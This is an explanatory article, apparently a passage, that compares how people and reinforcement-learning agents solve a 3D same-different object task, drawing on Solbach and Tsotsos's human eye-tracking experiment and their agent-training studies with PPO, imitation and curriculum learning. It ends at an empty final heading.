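# How reinforcement-learning agents and people solve the same visual tasks differently

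## Accuracy and strategy in a visual task

In a same-different task, an observer judges whether two stimuli are the same or different. Solbach and Tsotsos (2023), in *The psychophysics of human three-dimensional active visuospatial problem-solving*, tested people on a version that used two real objects built from blocks. Participants walked around the objects for as long as they liked and answered 93.8% of trials correctly. The same researchers later trained artificial agents on a simplified simulation of the task using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, report an accuracy of 98.1% for their best set-up, in which the agent chose among 12 fixed viewpoints.

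The agents and the people looked at the objects differently. In an average trial, a person made more than 90 fixations (brief periods when the gaze rests on one place) from a wide range of positions. The agents in the best set-up needed about five looks, and the most successful agent chose the same location 44.5% of the time. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the people had to walk and had no training, whereas the agents only picked from a short list of options and had practised over millions of trials. Still, the agents matched human accuracy without inspecting the objects as people do. Nearly all the direct evidence on this comparison comes from one laboratory.

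### What a psychophysical experiment records

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how measured properties of a stimulus relate to what an observer perceives and decides. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, divide an experiment into six ingredients: the measure, the stimulus, the observer, the task, the method and the analysis. The stimulus usually varies along a dimension the experimenter can measure and control, such as the brightness of a light or the angle between two objects. The task reduces natural behaviour to a response the experimenter can count. Hexley and colleagues write about people, but they allow that any organism with overt behaviour, or an algorithm, can serve as the observer. A person and a trained agent can therefore go through the same experiment.

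Many experiments offer only two answers. If an observer judges whether two patches of grey are the same, and the patches are identical in half the trials, guessing yields about 50% accuracy. A score of 75% is therefore only halfway between chance and perfection. For this reason, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), which draws on 25,000 online trials with more than 300 people, rescales accuracy so that chance is zero and the ceiling is one. This puts different kinds of task on a common scale.

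An overall percentage also doesn't show which trials went wrong. An observer who always answers "same" scores 50% on the 200 trials by getting every identical pair of patches right and every different pair wrong. Psychologists call a tendency to favor one answer response bias, and they can detect it by comparing errors across conditions, such as identical and different pairs.

Response time adds information that accuracy lacks. As Hexley and colleagues explain, observers answer quickly when a decision is easy and slowly when the stimulus is near the limit of what they can discern. When observers can move, the experimenter can also record how far the head travels, where each fixation falls and the order of the fixations, called the scanpath. These records depend on what the observer is trying to find out. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* recounts Alfred Yarbus's classic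 demonstration that people's eye movements over a picture changed drastically with the question he asked them about its contents.

### Shepard and Metzler's block figures

In the best-known same-different experiment, Shepard and Metzler (1971, *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*) timed eight adults as each compared 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. The subject pulled a right-hand lever if the two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape and a left-hand lever if they did not.

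In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed by a rotation of 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°, called their relative orientation. Some rotations turned the picture in its own plane, like a page turned on a desk. Others turned the depicted object in depth, which changed the drawing by bringing other faces of the cubes into view. In the remaining pairs, the second object was a mirror image of the first, usually rotated as well. Shepard and Metzler chose mirror images because a figure and its mirror image have the same number of cubes and bends, so subjects could not tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one of them had.

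The subjects answered wrongly on only 3.2% of trials. Their response times for "same" pairs rose in a straight line with the angle, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average slope corresponded to roughly 60° per second. For an angle θ in degrees, the time T in seconds was therefore approximately

T(θ) ≈ 1 + θ/60

which gives 2.5 seconds at 90° and 4 seconds at 180°, with a steeper line for the slower subjects. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the picture plane.

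All the subjects reported that they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could do this only up to a certain speed. Shepard and Metzler treated these reports with caution, but a steady rate of mental rotation would produce the straight line they measured. They also tried to estimate how much of the time was spent on preparation. In blocks of trials where the subjects knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance, the times fell by no more than 20%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, the experiment seemed to refute the behaviourist doctrine, still influential at the time, that thought depends entirely on language.

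The evidence that subjects used mental rotation came from their response times and what they said. Their 96.8% accuracy did not support this conclusion, since almost any competent method of comparison could have produced it.

Those subjects could not choose their viewpoint, because the experimenters fixed one view of each object at a distance of about 60 centimetres. Solbach and Tsotsos (2021), in *Active Observer Visual Problem-Solving Methods are Dynamically Hypothesized, Deployed and Tested*, add that response times of up to five seconds allowed plenty of time for eye movements, which the 1971 paper does not report.

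### Active vision

Shepard and Metzler left out every view in which one part of a figure wholly hid another, but someone looking at a real object may get such a view. A solid object always hides some of its own surface (self-occlusion), so a block that sticks out at the back may be invisible from the front. If two figures differ only in such a hidden block, they produce the same image from the front, and no analysis of that image can establish whether they match. Moving a few steps to the side may settle it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Active Visual Perception* that a stronger perception model may interpret the available data better but cannot fully make up for evidence the system never acquired.

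In active vision, the observer controls what it sees next by choosing where to look and from where. In computer science the idea goes back to the 1960s, when a team at the Stanford Research Institute began work on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan how to use its cameras and other sensors for a given task. In his 1970 doctoral thesis, J. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of that team, described a vision system in which the computer controlled the camera's settings. Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone wrote in 1971 that a recognition program might walk round an object to gather more information and resolve ambiguities. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces this history and notes that Barrow and Popplestone offered no method for doing this. Ruzena Bajcsy defined the idea more precisely in her papers of the 1980s.

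Definitions of active perception still differ in how strict they are. For Bajcsy and colleagues, an active perceiver knows why it wants to sense, then chooses what to perceive and determines how, when and where to do it. Knowing why matters most in this definition, because nearly any robot controls at least one of the other four. Li and colleagues propose a test that is easier to apply to a machine. The system must select an action partly for the visual evidence it expects to gain, and the resulting observation must influence a later estimate, plan or action. A camera on a fixed track fails this test, however many different views it collects.

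For human observers, Solbach and Tsotsos start from four questions posed by the vision scientists Iain Gilchrist and John Findlay: when an observer ends a fixation, where the gaze goes next, what information the observer takes in during a fixation, and how the observer combines that information with what came before and after. The fourth question involves memory, since a person who looks at one object and then at the other has to remember something about the first.

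### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes these choices mathematically. At each step the agent receives an observation, in this case an image from a simulated camera, and takes an action, such as viewing an object from a particular place or giving a final answer. An episode runs from the first observation to the answer and corresponds to a trial in the human experiment. The agent is trained to maximise a number called the reward. Solbach and Tsotsos set it at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.01 whenever the agent looked at neither object or chose a position outside the room. Apart from those penalties, the reward did not depend on how the agent inspected the objects.

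The learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes is its policy. Typically a policy assigns a probability to every available action, and training adjusts the probabilities so as to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards count for less in this total, which for rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Solbach and Tsotsos used 0.99. Ignoring penalties, a correct answer at the fifth step is therefore worth about 0.96 when discounted to the first step, and a correct answer at the ninetieth is worth about 0.41. If two policies are equally accurate and both better than chance, the quicker one receives more discounted reward.

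A problem is fully observable when the current observation contains all the information needed to choose the best next action. The same-different task is only partly observable because a single image shows only the near sides of the objects and may not show both objects. Different situations can therefore produce the same image, as the two figures with the hidden block did. A policy with memory can combine the current image with earlier ones. A memoryless policy acts on the current image alone, so it has to treat such situations alike. An agent with this kind of policy needs to reach a viewpoint from which one image contains enough information to answer.

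Newer systems fit the same scheme. *Think3D* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can teach a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) which views of a reconstructed scene to request and when. Each episode is a series of inputs and observations that ends in an answer.

Solbach and Tsotsos trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected and which led to less, then makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount in one update (here about 20%), so one lucky batch of episodes is less likely to undo earlier learning.

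### Equal scores, different strategies

A strategy is the way an observer looks, moves and uses memory to reach an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Two observers can give almost all the same answers and still use different strategies.

Two hypothetical observers, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 100 pairs of block figures, half of them "same" and half "different". Ana looks back and forth between the objects and matches them part by part. Her attention occasionally slips, and she gets two pairs of each kind wrong. Ben walks once round each object, counts its blocks and compares the totals. He gets every "same" pair right, and he catches 46 of the "different" pairs because their block counts differ. Both observers score 96%, and they give the same answer on at least 92 pairs.

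Their scanpaths would immediately distinguish Ana from Ben. Their errors also offer a clue, because Ben errs only on "different" pairs with equal numbers of blocks. Changing the stimuli would reveal even more. If the experimenter makes every "different" pair a mirror-image pair, as Shepard and Metzler did, Ben will answer "same" on every trial and drop to 50% accuracy, whereas Ana can continue much as before.

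Real data can be similarly ambiguous. Churchland and Kiani (2016), in *Connecting model to mechanism in decision-making*, point out that a 10% lapse rate in a two-choice task may mean that the task is too difficult, or that the subject has stopped attending on 20% of trials and guesses on those, getting half right. For machines, Li and colleagues warn that better final performance does not by itself show that a policy has gathered more useful visual evidence, because the gain may come from another part of the system.

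Before they trained any agent on the task, Solbach and Tsotsos thought it quite likely that a machine could learn to solve it by brute force, viewing every side of both objects and then comparing the views. They doubted that such a solution would explain much about people. People seemed to them to settle simple cases quickly, take more views in harder ones, and rarely look at an object from all sides. In 2021 they conceded that this description was still subjective, and they had begun recording people with real objects to test it.

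## How people compare two objects they can walk around

The recordings of people with real objects grew out of a small pilot at York University in Toronto. For *Visual attention and its intimate links to spatial cognition* (2018), Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues built five objects from plywood blocks, all painted light yellow, and asked eight people whether the two objects in a pair were the same. Participants answered 37.8% of trials correctly when they had only a printed picture of each object, and 80.9% when they could walk around the real objects, set in the same orientations.

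People scored below chance with pictures, so the pictures may have misled them as well as leaving out information. With about 60 trials, though, part of the shortfall could be bad luck. Shepard and Metzler had avoided views that completely hid part of a figure, but some of the pilot's pictures hid the parts that distinguished the two objects.

On average, participants took 25 views, moved 19.4 metres and spent 53.3 seconds on each trial. Tsotsos and colleagues saw no small set of viewpoints that would be enough for the task. Accuracy still fell from about 87% when the objects differed by 25° in orientation to about 69% at 180°. The pilot could not record eye movements. Participants wore a camera on a construction helmet, and the experimenters asked them to turn their heads instead of their eyes.

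### Objects, room and instructions

For the main experiment in *Blocks World Revisited*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2021) designed a new set of 3D-printed objects. Each has a flat rectangular base with identical bars rising from it and branching at right angles. The set contains four easy objects with seven elements each (counting the base), four medium ones with ten and four hard ones with 18. Solbach and Tsotsos chose these sizes based on earlier studies, in which people classified similar objects with over 98% accuracy at up to seven elements, 89% at around ten and 57% at around 18.

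In early tests with simpler objects, participants soon found that they could compare the objects by counting blocks. The designers therefore made the four objects at each level by changing the orientation of one element, and they always drew "different" pairs from a single level. Both objects in a pair then had the same number of blocks, so a participant who only counted blocks would answer "same" on every trial.

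The two objects stood on posts 1.2 metres apart, in a curtained area of about 3.4 by 4.3 metres. Their orientations differed by 0°, 90° or 180°. Participants began each trial facing the curtain, then turned around on a signal. They started either equally far from both objects, in line with them so that the nearer object stood in front of the other, or in a corner. They could walk anywhere in the area but could not touch the objects. A trial ended when the participant said "same" or "different".

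The 47 participants were between 19 and 52 years old, with an average age of 23. Each completed 18 trials without feedback, six at each level, for a total of 846. Three levels, three orientations, three starting positions and two possible answers give 54 combinations, so each came up about 16 times. Solbach's doctoral dissertation, *Active Observers in a 3D World* (2022), gives the most detailed account of the experiment and reproduces the instructions. The experimenter asked participants to answer as quickly as possible but only when confident, and told them that taking another look was better than answering wrongly. Some of the looking described below may therefore reflect the caution that these instructions encouraged.

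Participants wore glasses that recorded the direction of their gaze 50 times a second, while cameras around the room tracked their heads 120 times a second. *PESAO* (2020) describes this set-up, which leaves the wearer free of cables. A fixation was any period in which the gaze moved slower than 30° per second. The average error in gaze direction was 1.42°, or about 4 centimetres at a distance of 1.7 metres, which is twice the thickness of the 2-centimetre bars. From a distance, the recordings reliably show which object a person was looking at, but not always which block.

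### Accuracy and effort

To reach their 93.8% accuracy, participants took 47.5 seconds per trial on average, moved their heads 16.6 metres and made 92 fixations on the objects. No trial involved fewer than six fixations, and a few involved about 800. Solbach and Tsotsos give these averages for the three levels in the version published in *Scientific Reports*:

| Objects | Elements | Accuracy | Fixations | Time |
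|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 96.1% | 76.6 | 40.0 s |
| Medium | 10 | 94.2% | 79.5 | 42.0 s |
| Hard | 18 | 91.2% | 121.1 | 60.5 s |

The differences in fixations and time are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. People kept their accuracy roughly level on larger objects by looking for longer.

People looked a great deal even when they hardly seemed to need to. In the easiest condition, a participant turned around to see two easy objects side by side in the same orientation, and nobody made a mistake. Solbach found that people still averaged about 65 fixations, 11 metres of movement and 30 seconds. The number of fixations varied widely, from 20 in one trial to 140 in another. Across the whole experiment, no one answered without moving their head at least a metre, although a participant standing at an equal distance from the objects could see both without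 taking a step.

People needed about 10 to 20 more fixations for identical pairs than for different ones, as well as more time and movement. This is consistent with comparing objects part by part, because one mismatch is enough to prove that two objects differ, but people have to check every part to be sure that they match.

Participants also made more fixations and moved further on trials they got wrong. Solbach found that wrong answers took about 9 to 20 seconds longer, depending on the level, and that in one such trial the participant covered almost 100 metres. The pairs people found hardest probably both prolonged the search and led to mistakes. At 93.8% accuracy, only about 52 of the 846 answers were wrong, so any finding about errors rests on few trials.

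The effect of relative orientation on accuracy is uncertain. For easy objects, accuracy was 100% at 0° and fell as the angle grew. For medium and hard objects, Solbach and Tsotsos report that people did best at 90°. However, they give 90% as the best result for hard objects and 91.2% as the average, so one of these figures must be wrong. They call the overall effect significant (p = 0.041, just below the usual threshold of 0.05), but Solbach had found no significant effect in the same trials using a different statistical test (p = 0.132).

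Orientation had a clearer effect on effort. Participants moved 2 to 5 metres more when the objects were 90° apart than when they were aligned, and a further 1 to 5 metres at 180°. Their response times also rose roughly linearly with the angle, which Solbach and Tsotsos see as consistent with Shepard and Metzler's result. However, this is weaker evidence of mental rotation than Shepard and Metzler's. Three angles are few for establishing a linear relationship, and participants could instead walk to where one object looked like the other, which would also take longer at larger angles.

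Solbach concludes that people compare objects differently from computer algorithms that check whether two solids are congruent, but the data cannot support this conclusion. The best general algorithm takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of elements, while Solbach estimates that people's response times grow more slowly, roughly in proportion to n. Such growth rates describe what happens as objects become very large, and the experiment used only three sizes. The average response time rose 5% from 7 elements to 10, and 44% from 10 to 18.

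### The effect of practice

In their first report on the 846 trials, in 2021, Solbach and Tsotsos found no discernible learning effect in accuracy, fixations or head movement. In their fuller 2023 analysis, accuracy again stayed flat, but fixations, response time and movement all fell significantly over a participant's trials. With medium objects, the median response time dropped from about 47 seconds on the first trial to 29 seconds on the last two. With easy objects, head movement fell from about 16 metres to 10.

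Solbach and Tsotsos conclude that people have effective solutions from the start and then make them more efficient. The flat accuracy is only limited evidence for this, because the average participant made about one mistake in 18 trials and never found out which trial it was, which left little room to improve and little to learn from. Participants may have become faster because they found better ways of comparing objects, or just because they got used to the glasses, the room and the procedure.

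### Where the gaze went

Solbach and Tsotsos call the object that received more fixations in a trial the primary object and the other one the secondary object. On average, the primary object received 59.5% of the fixations and the secondary 40.5%, regardless of complexity, orientation or starting position. They argue that people's search was not random or uninformed, because a brute-force search would have split the fixations evenly.

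The argument is weaker against an observer who looks at random than against one who divides fixations equally between the objects, because the primary object is defined as the one that receives more fixations. If each of 92 fixations were equally likely to fall on either object, the primary object would receive about 54% of them on average. This percentage would be higher in trials with fewer fixations, or if successive fixations tended to stay on the same object.

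People tended to keep looking at the same object rather than switch after each fixation. About 19% of fixations were single, meaning that the fixations just before and after were on the other object. Another 18% came in pairs on the same object, 12% came in threes, and 18% belonged to runs of more than eight. Single fixations and pairs were most common when the objects were aligned, and long runs became more common as the angle or the number of blocks increased.

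When the objects are aligned, a person can check a block against its counterpart with one eye movement. If one object faces the other way, the counterpart may be out of sight, and the person has to look at several parts, walk and look again. Solbach and Tsotsos ask whether people use the long runs of looks at one object to build an internal model of it and then compare that model with the other object, but they leave the question open. Long runs would also occur without such a model if people just kept their eyes on an object as they walked around it.

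### Recurring patterns of action

The recordings contain about 80,000 fixations, and standard software for finding patterns in movement data returned either nothing or large, meaningless patterns. Solbach therefore looked for clues in a questionnaire that participants had completed after their last trial. Many of them wrote, for example, that they had looked for a particular structure on one object and then searched for it on the other. With such reports as a guide, Solbach labelled the videos by hand, wrote a definition for each behaviour that recurred and checked it against other trials. A pattern-mining program then searched the labelled sequences and found 50 recurring chains of actions. Most are built from five strategies:

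| Strategy | What the observer does | Participants who reported it | Participants whose recordings show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Gist | Views an object from different sides; the measure is how many of eight sectors around it the observer has looked from | 27 | 47 |
| Divide and Conquer | Splits an object into smaller parts and compares each with the other object | 32 (together with Coarse to Fine) | 47 |
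| Coarse to Fine | Looks at parts of an object with more and longer fixations as time goes on | 32 (together with Divide and Conquer) | 47 |
| Alternating Fixation | Looks back and forth between the same parts of both objects at least twice, with the head mostly still | 18 | 47 |
| Alternating View | Does the same, but also moves to a new viewpoint | 16 | 47 |

In Solbach's example of Global Gist, a participant comparing two different medium objects looked at one of them from only three of the eight sectors, making 11 fixations from the first, four from the second and six from the third. In an example of Divide and Conquer, a participant spread seven fixations over a large area of a hard object, returned to make four more in the same area, and finally made one on the joint between two blocks.

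The order of the strategies varied with the objects. In the most common chains of strategies for easy and medium objects, Divide and Conquer always followed Global Gist, and Coarse to Fine came next in 37% of cases. For hard objects, the common chains always included Coarse to Fine. When the two objects were the same, nearly all trials ended with one of a few related chains. When they differed, Solbach found no common ending, perhaps because people stopped whenever they found the mismatch.

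In one recorded trial, a participant's ninth, the two objects were easy and identical, with a relative orientation of 90°, and the participant started at an equal distance from both. Trials usually opened with three to five seconds in which the participant turned from the curtain, scanned the room and glanced at each object. From 3.4 seconds, this participant's actions followed a chain that Solbach found in every trial with easy objects, beginning with Global Gist and Divide and Conquer. The participant then made more comparisons, followed by a chain typical of the end of trials with identical objects, and correctly answered "same" after 24.2 seconds, having changed fixation 32 times and moved 10 metres.

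Solbach's diagram of this trial has many side branches. When Solbach and Tsotsos first published it in 2021, they described the branches that led to no answer as rejected hypotheses. The caption in the 2022 dissertation describes the branches only as marking where a strategy starts and ends. The recording alone is not enough to tell which description is right, because it contains positions and gaze directions, and a person who has rejected an idea may look at the same places as one who has finished a routine check.

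The strategies are also so broad that finding them everywhere is unsurprising. Any fixation on an object comes from one of the eight sectors, so every participant was bound to show some Global Gist. And because the questionnaires guided the labelling, the recordings do not independently confirm what the participants reported. Someone who has not read the questionnaires could test the labels by applying the definitions to the same videos. Solbach and Tsotsos's public repository contains the data and code for this.

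### Do people plan and remember?

In 2023, Solbach and Tsotsos wrote that the sequences strongly suggest that people form hypotheses and test them. In 2025, after using 791 of the human trials to train agents, they went further and argued that people follow a planned, exploratory strategy. They also argued that people must be using memory, because looking at one object at a time makes sense only if they remember its features when they turn to the other.

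The argument about memory is sound but incomplete. The objects are about 40° apart when seen from the starting position, which is equally far from both, and human vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the point of gaze. A person inspecting a joint on one object therefore cannot see the matching joint equally well, and has to remember something about the first while moving their eyes to the second.

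How much people need to remember, and for how long, depends on how they compare the objects. A person who checks one joint and immediately looks across needs to remember a single detail for a fraction of a second, while a person who studies one object from three sides before walking to the other needs to remember far more. The recordings do not distinguish a participant who remembers an earlier view from one who has forgotten it and looks again. Tsotsos and colleagues had already said that their pilot did not directly reveal what people remembered.

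The questionnaires contain better hints that people relied on memory and sometimes found it inadequate. One participant, unable to compare two parts directly, wrote, "I used my hands to remember the shape". Another wanted to answer but had forgotten whether an element pointed left or right. However, participants wrote down these recollections after 18 trials. An experimenter could measure memory more directly by changing one object while the participant looks at the other and checking whether the participant notices.

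The evidence for planning is weaker. Participants adapted to the pair in front of them, stopping sooner when the objects differed and looking for longer when the objects were larger or further out of alignment. But an observer who always moved to the nearest unchecked part and stopped at the first mismatch would do the same without planning beyond the next look. Showing that people plan would require finding behaviour that this simple observer would not produce. Solbach and Tsotsos said in 2021 that the experiment was one of discovery and tested no hypothesis, and their later analyses do not compare people with such an observer. The case that people use plans and hypotheses therefore rests mostly on the hand-labelled strategies, which depend partly on what participants said about themselves.

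The design also limits how far the results generalize. Solbach and Tsotsos used the same three poses in all trials, so we can infer little from the results about rotations between 0° and 90°. All twelve objects belong to one family, with one colour, one texture and only right angles. People might need far fewer looks to compare objects with curved surfaces, distinctive markings or familiar shapes.

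The participants had no training on the task, but all had spent at least 19 years seeing solid objects from different sides. Solbach and Tsotsos attribute the high accuracy to techniques that are partly innate and partly learned over a lifetime. An experiment with adults cannot separate what is innate from what is learned, or show how much earlier practice people needed to do well on the first trial.

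## Training agents on the same task

A reinforcement-learning agent starts without the experience people bring to the task. Its neural network's weights are random before training, so it has to learn to move, keep an object in view and decide when to answer, as well as to tell whether two objects match. In his 2022 dissertation, Solbach describes the first attempts to teach an agent all of this at once.

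He used a simulation because a real robot would take too long. An earlier project had collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts to train robot arms. At the human average of 47.5 seconds per trial, that many same-different trials would take almost 15 months without a break, even if changing the objects took no time.

### Seven versions of the task

The simulated room had the same dimensions as the curtained area in the human experiment and contained computer models of the same twelve objects. The agent was a floating camera that captured a 200 × 200 pixel grey-scale image at every step. Of its twelve possible actions, six moved the camera 10 centimetres (forward, backward, left, right, up or down), four turned it by 10°, and two gave an answer and ended the episode.

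The agent earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent with accuracy a, written as a fraction, earns 2a − 1 on average. This is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Solbach tried about a dozen other reward rules, including one that rewarded the agent for looking at the objects, but the +1/−1 rule worked best.

He trained agents with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm that also learns from a store of older episodes. Neither algorithm learned the task in 100 million steps. The average reward stayed close to 0, and the agents hardly moved before guessing.

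The number of possible views and the shortness of random episodes may explain this. The camera could occupy 24,854 positions and point in 648 directions from each, which makes about 16 million views. (Solbach gets 32 million by counting each view once per object.) Two of the twelve actions end the episode, so an agent that chooses at random takes only five other actions on average before it answers. Five steps of 10 centimetres or 10° seldom reveal enough to beat guessing, so the agent has little chance to learn that looking around helps.

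Solbach then made the task easier in stages:

| Version | What the agent does | Objects | Accuracy | Moves per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Moves and turns in small steps | Twelve block objects | About 50% | Under 1 |
| II | Moves in small steps; the camera aims itself at an object | Twelve block objects | About 50% | Under 1 |
| III | Jumps to any of 700 cells in the room; the camera aims itself | Twelve block objects | About 50% | Under 1 |
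| IV | Same as III | Sphere and cube | About 50% | Under 1 |
| V | Moves across a flat 5 × 5 grid, seeing one cell at a time from above | Square and circle | 69.5% | 33.9 |
| VI | Searches two cells for each object | Square and circle | 85.9% | 4.2 |
| VII | Switches between the two objects | Square and circle | 95.3% | 2.8 |

No agent learned versions I to IV, which are three-dimensional. The dissertation's text also lists version V in this group, but its table describes V as a flat grid and its results include an accuracy for it.

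Version IV is the most informative failure because it shows that the intricate shapes of the block objects cannot have been the only obstacle. The agent could jump anywhere, the camera aimed itself, and a sphere looks nothing like a cube, yet the agent still guessed. It is harder to say what made version V learnable, because Solbach changed several things at once. The agent had four moves instead of 700 destinations, looked straight down at flat shapes, and used a much smaller neural network. He reports that a larger network learned nothing in the three simplest versions.

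Even in version VII, where one of the two shapes was always in view, the agent got about one trial in 20 wrong. Solbach thought an agent should have learned such a simple task perfectly.

Agents' errors also differed from people's. Agents were less accurate when the objects were the same, whereas people in Solbach and Tsotsos's experiment were slightly more accurate (94.3% correct, against 91.6% when the objects were different). Agents moved more before correct answers, while people moved more before wrong ones. Both moved more when the objects were the same. But the tasks were very different, since agents searched a few cells for a square or a circle and people walked around two block figures. Solbach accepts that his results can't be compared directly with the human experiment.

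Solbach concludes that reinforcement learning does not suit the task. He argues that trial and error works only when there are few possibilities to explore or when existing data can give the agent a start, and that people plan a solution from what they already know instead of learning the task. His experiments show only that two algorithms failed to find a solution from a random starting point within 100 million steps. We can't infer from them how an agent with prior visual experience would do. Solbach suggested teaching agents a progression of small sub-tasks, and the later experiments took a step in that direction.

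### From walking to choosing from a list

By May 2025, the researchers had added curriculum learning, in which an agent trains on a planned sequence of lessons, and imitation of human trials. In the conference abstract *Deep Reinforcement Learning's Struggle with Visuospatial Reasoning*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) report that only curriculum learning worked, and that they still had to simplify the task until it had "only distant relevance to the original human task". The full paper, which followed in November, presents the outcome more favourably, as a success for lessons based on human data.

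For the November paper, Solbach and Tsotsos built a simulated room of 3 by 4 metres, with the objects 1.2 metres apart at a height of 1.5 metres. The agent received colour images of 512 × 512 pixels. In the continuous version of the room, it could move freely, which allows more than 500 million combinations of position and direction if a step is 5 centimetres or 5°.

The other six versions restricted the agent to 6, 12, 24, 48, 72 or 96 positions, which the paper calls viewpoints. The agent picked a position and one of the two objects, and the simulation put the camera there and pointed it at that object. The agent no longer had to find its way around the room or learn to aim the camera. It had two views to choose from per position, so 12 positions gave it 24 views and 96 gave it 192.

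The reward was again +1 or −1. The small penalties for looking at neither object or leaving the room should rarely, if ever, apply in the six restricted versions, because every option is inside the room with the camera aimed at an object.

Solbach and Tsotsos trained each set-up 12 times and stopped a run when the reward had not improved for at least 5 million episodes. They left out runs that failed because of an unlucky random start or catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as training continues. Their averages therefore measure how well an agent performs when training succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. They do not report how many runs they left out for each set-up, so an average of 98.1% could come from twelve good agents or from two. They still report accuracies of 50% or 0% for set-ups that no agent learned, so they cannot have left out failed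 runs from every set-up.

### Plain PPO

Solbach and Tsotsos first trained agents with PPO on trials in random order, mixing all levels of complexity and all three relative orientations from the start. This worked only with 6 positions, where the agents reached 94.1% accuracy with an average of 5.65 looks, mostly from one position. With 12 to 96 positions, accuracy was about 50%.

The agents scored 0% in the continuous room. An agent can score worse than guessing if it never answers, and the paper reports that these agents often gave no answer.

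Adding positions makes it harder to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. Suppose an untrained agent is equally likely to choose any view or either answer. With 6 positions, it has 12 views and two answers to choose from, so it takes about six looks on average before answering. With 96 positions, it takes about 96. The algorithm then has to use a single reward, +1 or −1, to work out which of those looks were useful. Early in training, the answer is also a guess, so the reward provides almost no information about the looks.

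### Imitating people

Solbach and Tsotsos trained agents on recordings of 791 of the 846 human trials, using two imitation methods, each combined with PPO. The recordings might have given the agents a better start.

Behavioural cloning uses each step of a human trial to train a network to predict what the person did next from what they saw. A small mistake can put the agent in a situation that never occurs in the recordings, so it has no example to follow.

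Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's. The other, the agent's policy, earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as human. The agent can try actions that no person took and still receive feedback on whether the result looks human.

Solbach and Tsotsos tried behavioural cloning 72 times without success, and the average reward stayed near 0 over 12 million episodes. Their attempts with GAIL also failed. In the run they show as typical, progress stopped after 2.5 million episodes.

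They think the likely cause is that people moved freely while agents chose from a list. To convert the recordings, they assigned each human fixation to the nearest position on the grid. They kept the order and timing of the fixations but dropped the movements between them, and assumed that people always looked at the centre of an object. This loses a great deal of information. If a participant stood still and checked three joints on one object, the converted trial contains the same view three times and no record of what the participant was checking.

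Behavioural cloning may also be difficult because answers make up only about 1% of the examples. At about 92 fixations per trial, 791 trials contain some 73,000 looks but only 791 answers, so a network can predict human actions well by almost always choosing to look again.

GAIL had a different problem because its discriminator scored only the agent's observations and not its actions, according to the paper's list of settings. An agent could therefore score well by visiting the same views as people, whatever answer it gave. The list also gives the discriminator a learning rate of 128, the same number listed for its hidden units. The agents' learning rate was 0.0003, so 128 is presumably a copying error. If the researchers did use 128, that alone could explain the failure.

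The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether human behaviour can teach an agent this task. A fairer test would keep the exact target of each fixation and let the agent move as people did, but no agent has yet learned the continuous version of the task by any method.

### Two lesson plans

Curriculum learning worked better. Solbach and Tsotsos divided the task into 13 lessons and again trained with PPO. Lessons 1 to 4 use easy objects, first at one relative orientation at a time and then at all three together. Lessons 5 to 8 do the same with objects of medium difficulty, lessons 9 to 12 use hard ones, and lesson 13 mixes all the objects and orientations.

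The researchers compared two training orders. The naive plan always goes from 0° to 90° to 180°, which seems the natural progression from easy to hard. The human-informed plan bases the order on the human participants' accuracy. The order stays the same for easy objects, but for medium and hard objects the agent starts at 90°, the angle at which people were most accurate.

The paper's text lists what comes next as 90°, 0°, 180°, which matches the ranking in the human data, but its table of lessons has 90°, 180°, 0°. Depending on which order is correct, the two plans differ in the position of four or six of the 13 lessons.

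These are the accuracies for all three ways of training with PPO, with the average number of looks where the text gives it:

| Positions | Random order | Naive plan | Human-informed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1% (5.65 looks) | 95.9% (22.21 looks) | 96.8% |
| 12 | About 50% | 97.9% (10.62 looks) | 98.1% (5.11 looks) |
| 24 | About 50% | 92.6% (16.27 looks) | 93.8% |
| 48 | About 50% | 0% | 78.6% |
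| 72 and 96 | About 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Continuous | 0% | Not stated | 0% |

Either plan made the versions with 12 and 24 positions learnable. With 6 positions, where PPO had already succeeded, the naive plan added less than two percentage points and almost quadrupled the number of looks. That version has only 12 different views, so an agent that takes 22 looks must request some of them again. Each request counts as a look, even if the image does not change.

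Solbach and Tsotsos report that in one naive training run with 6 positions, the agent learned the early lessons quickly and the harder ones slowly. Progress levelled off at around 14 million episodes, and the researchers stopped the run at 18 million, when the reward suddenly dropped to zero.

The paper also reports that the best of the 12 attempts reached an average reward of 0.78. If no penalties applied, that corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, well below the 95.9% reported for this set-up. One possible explanation is that agents try unlikely actions during training and do so less often when tested, but the paper does not describe the test procedure.

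### Did the human data help?

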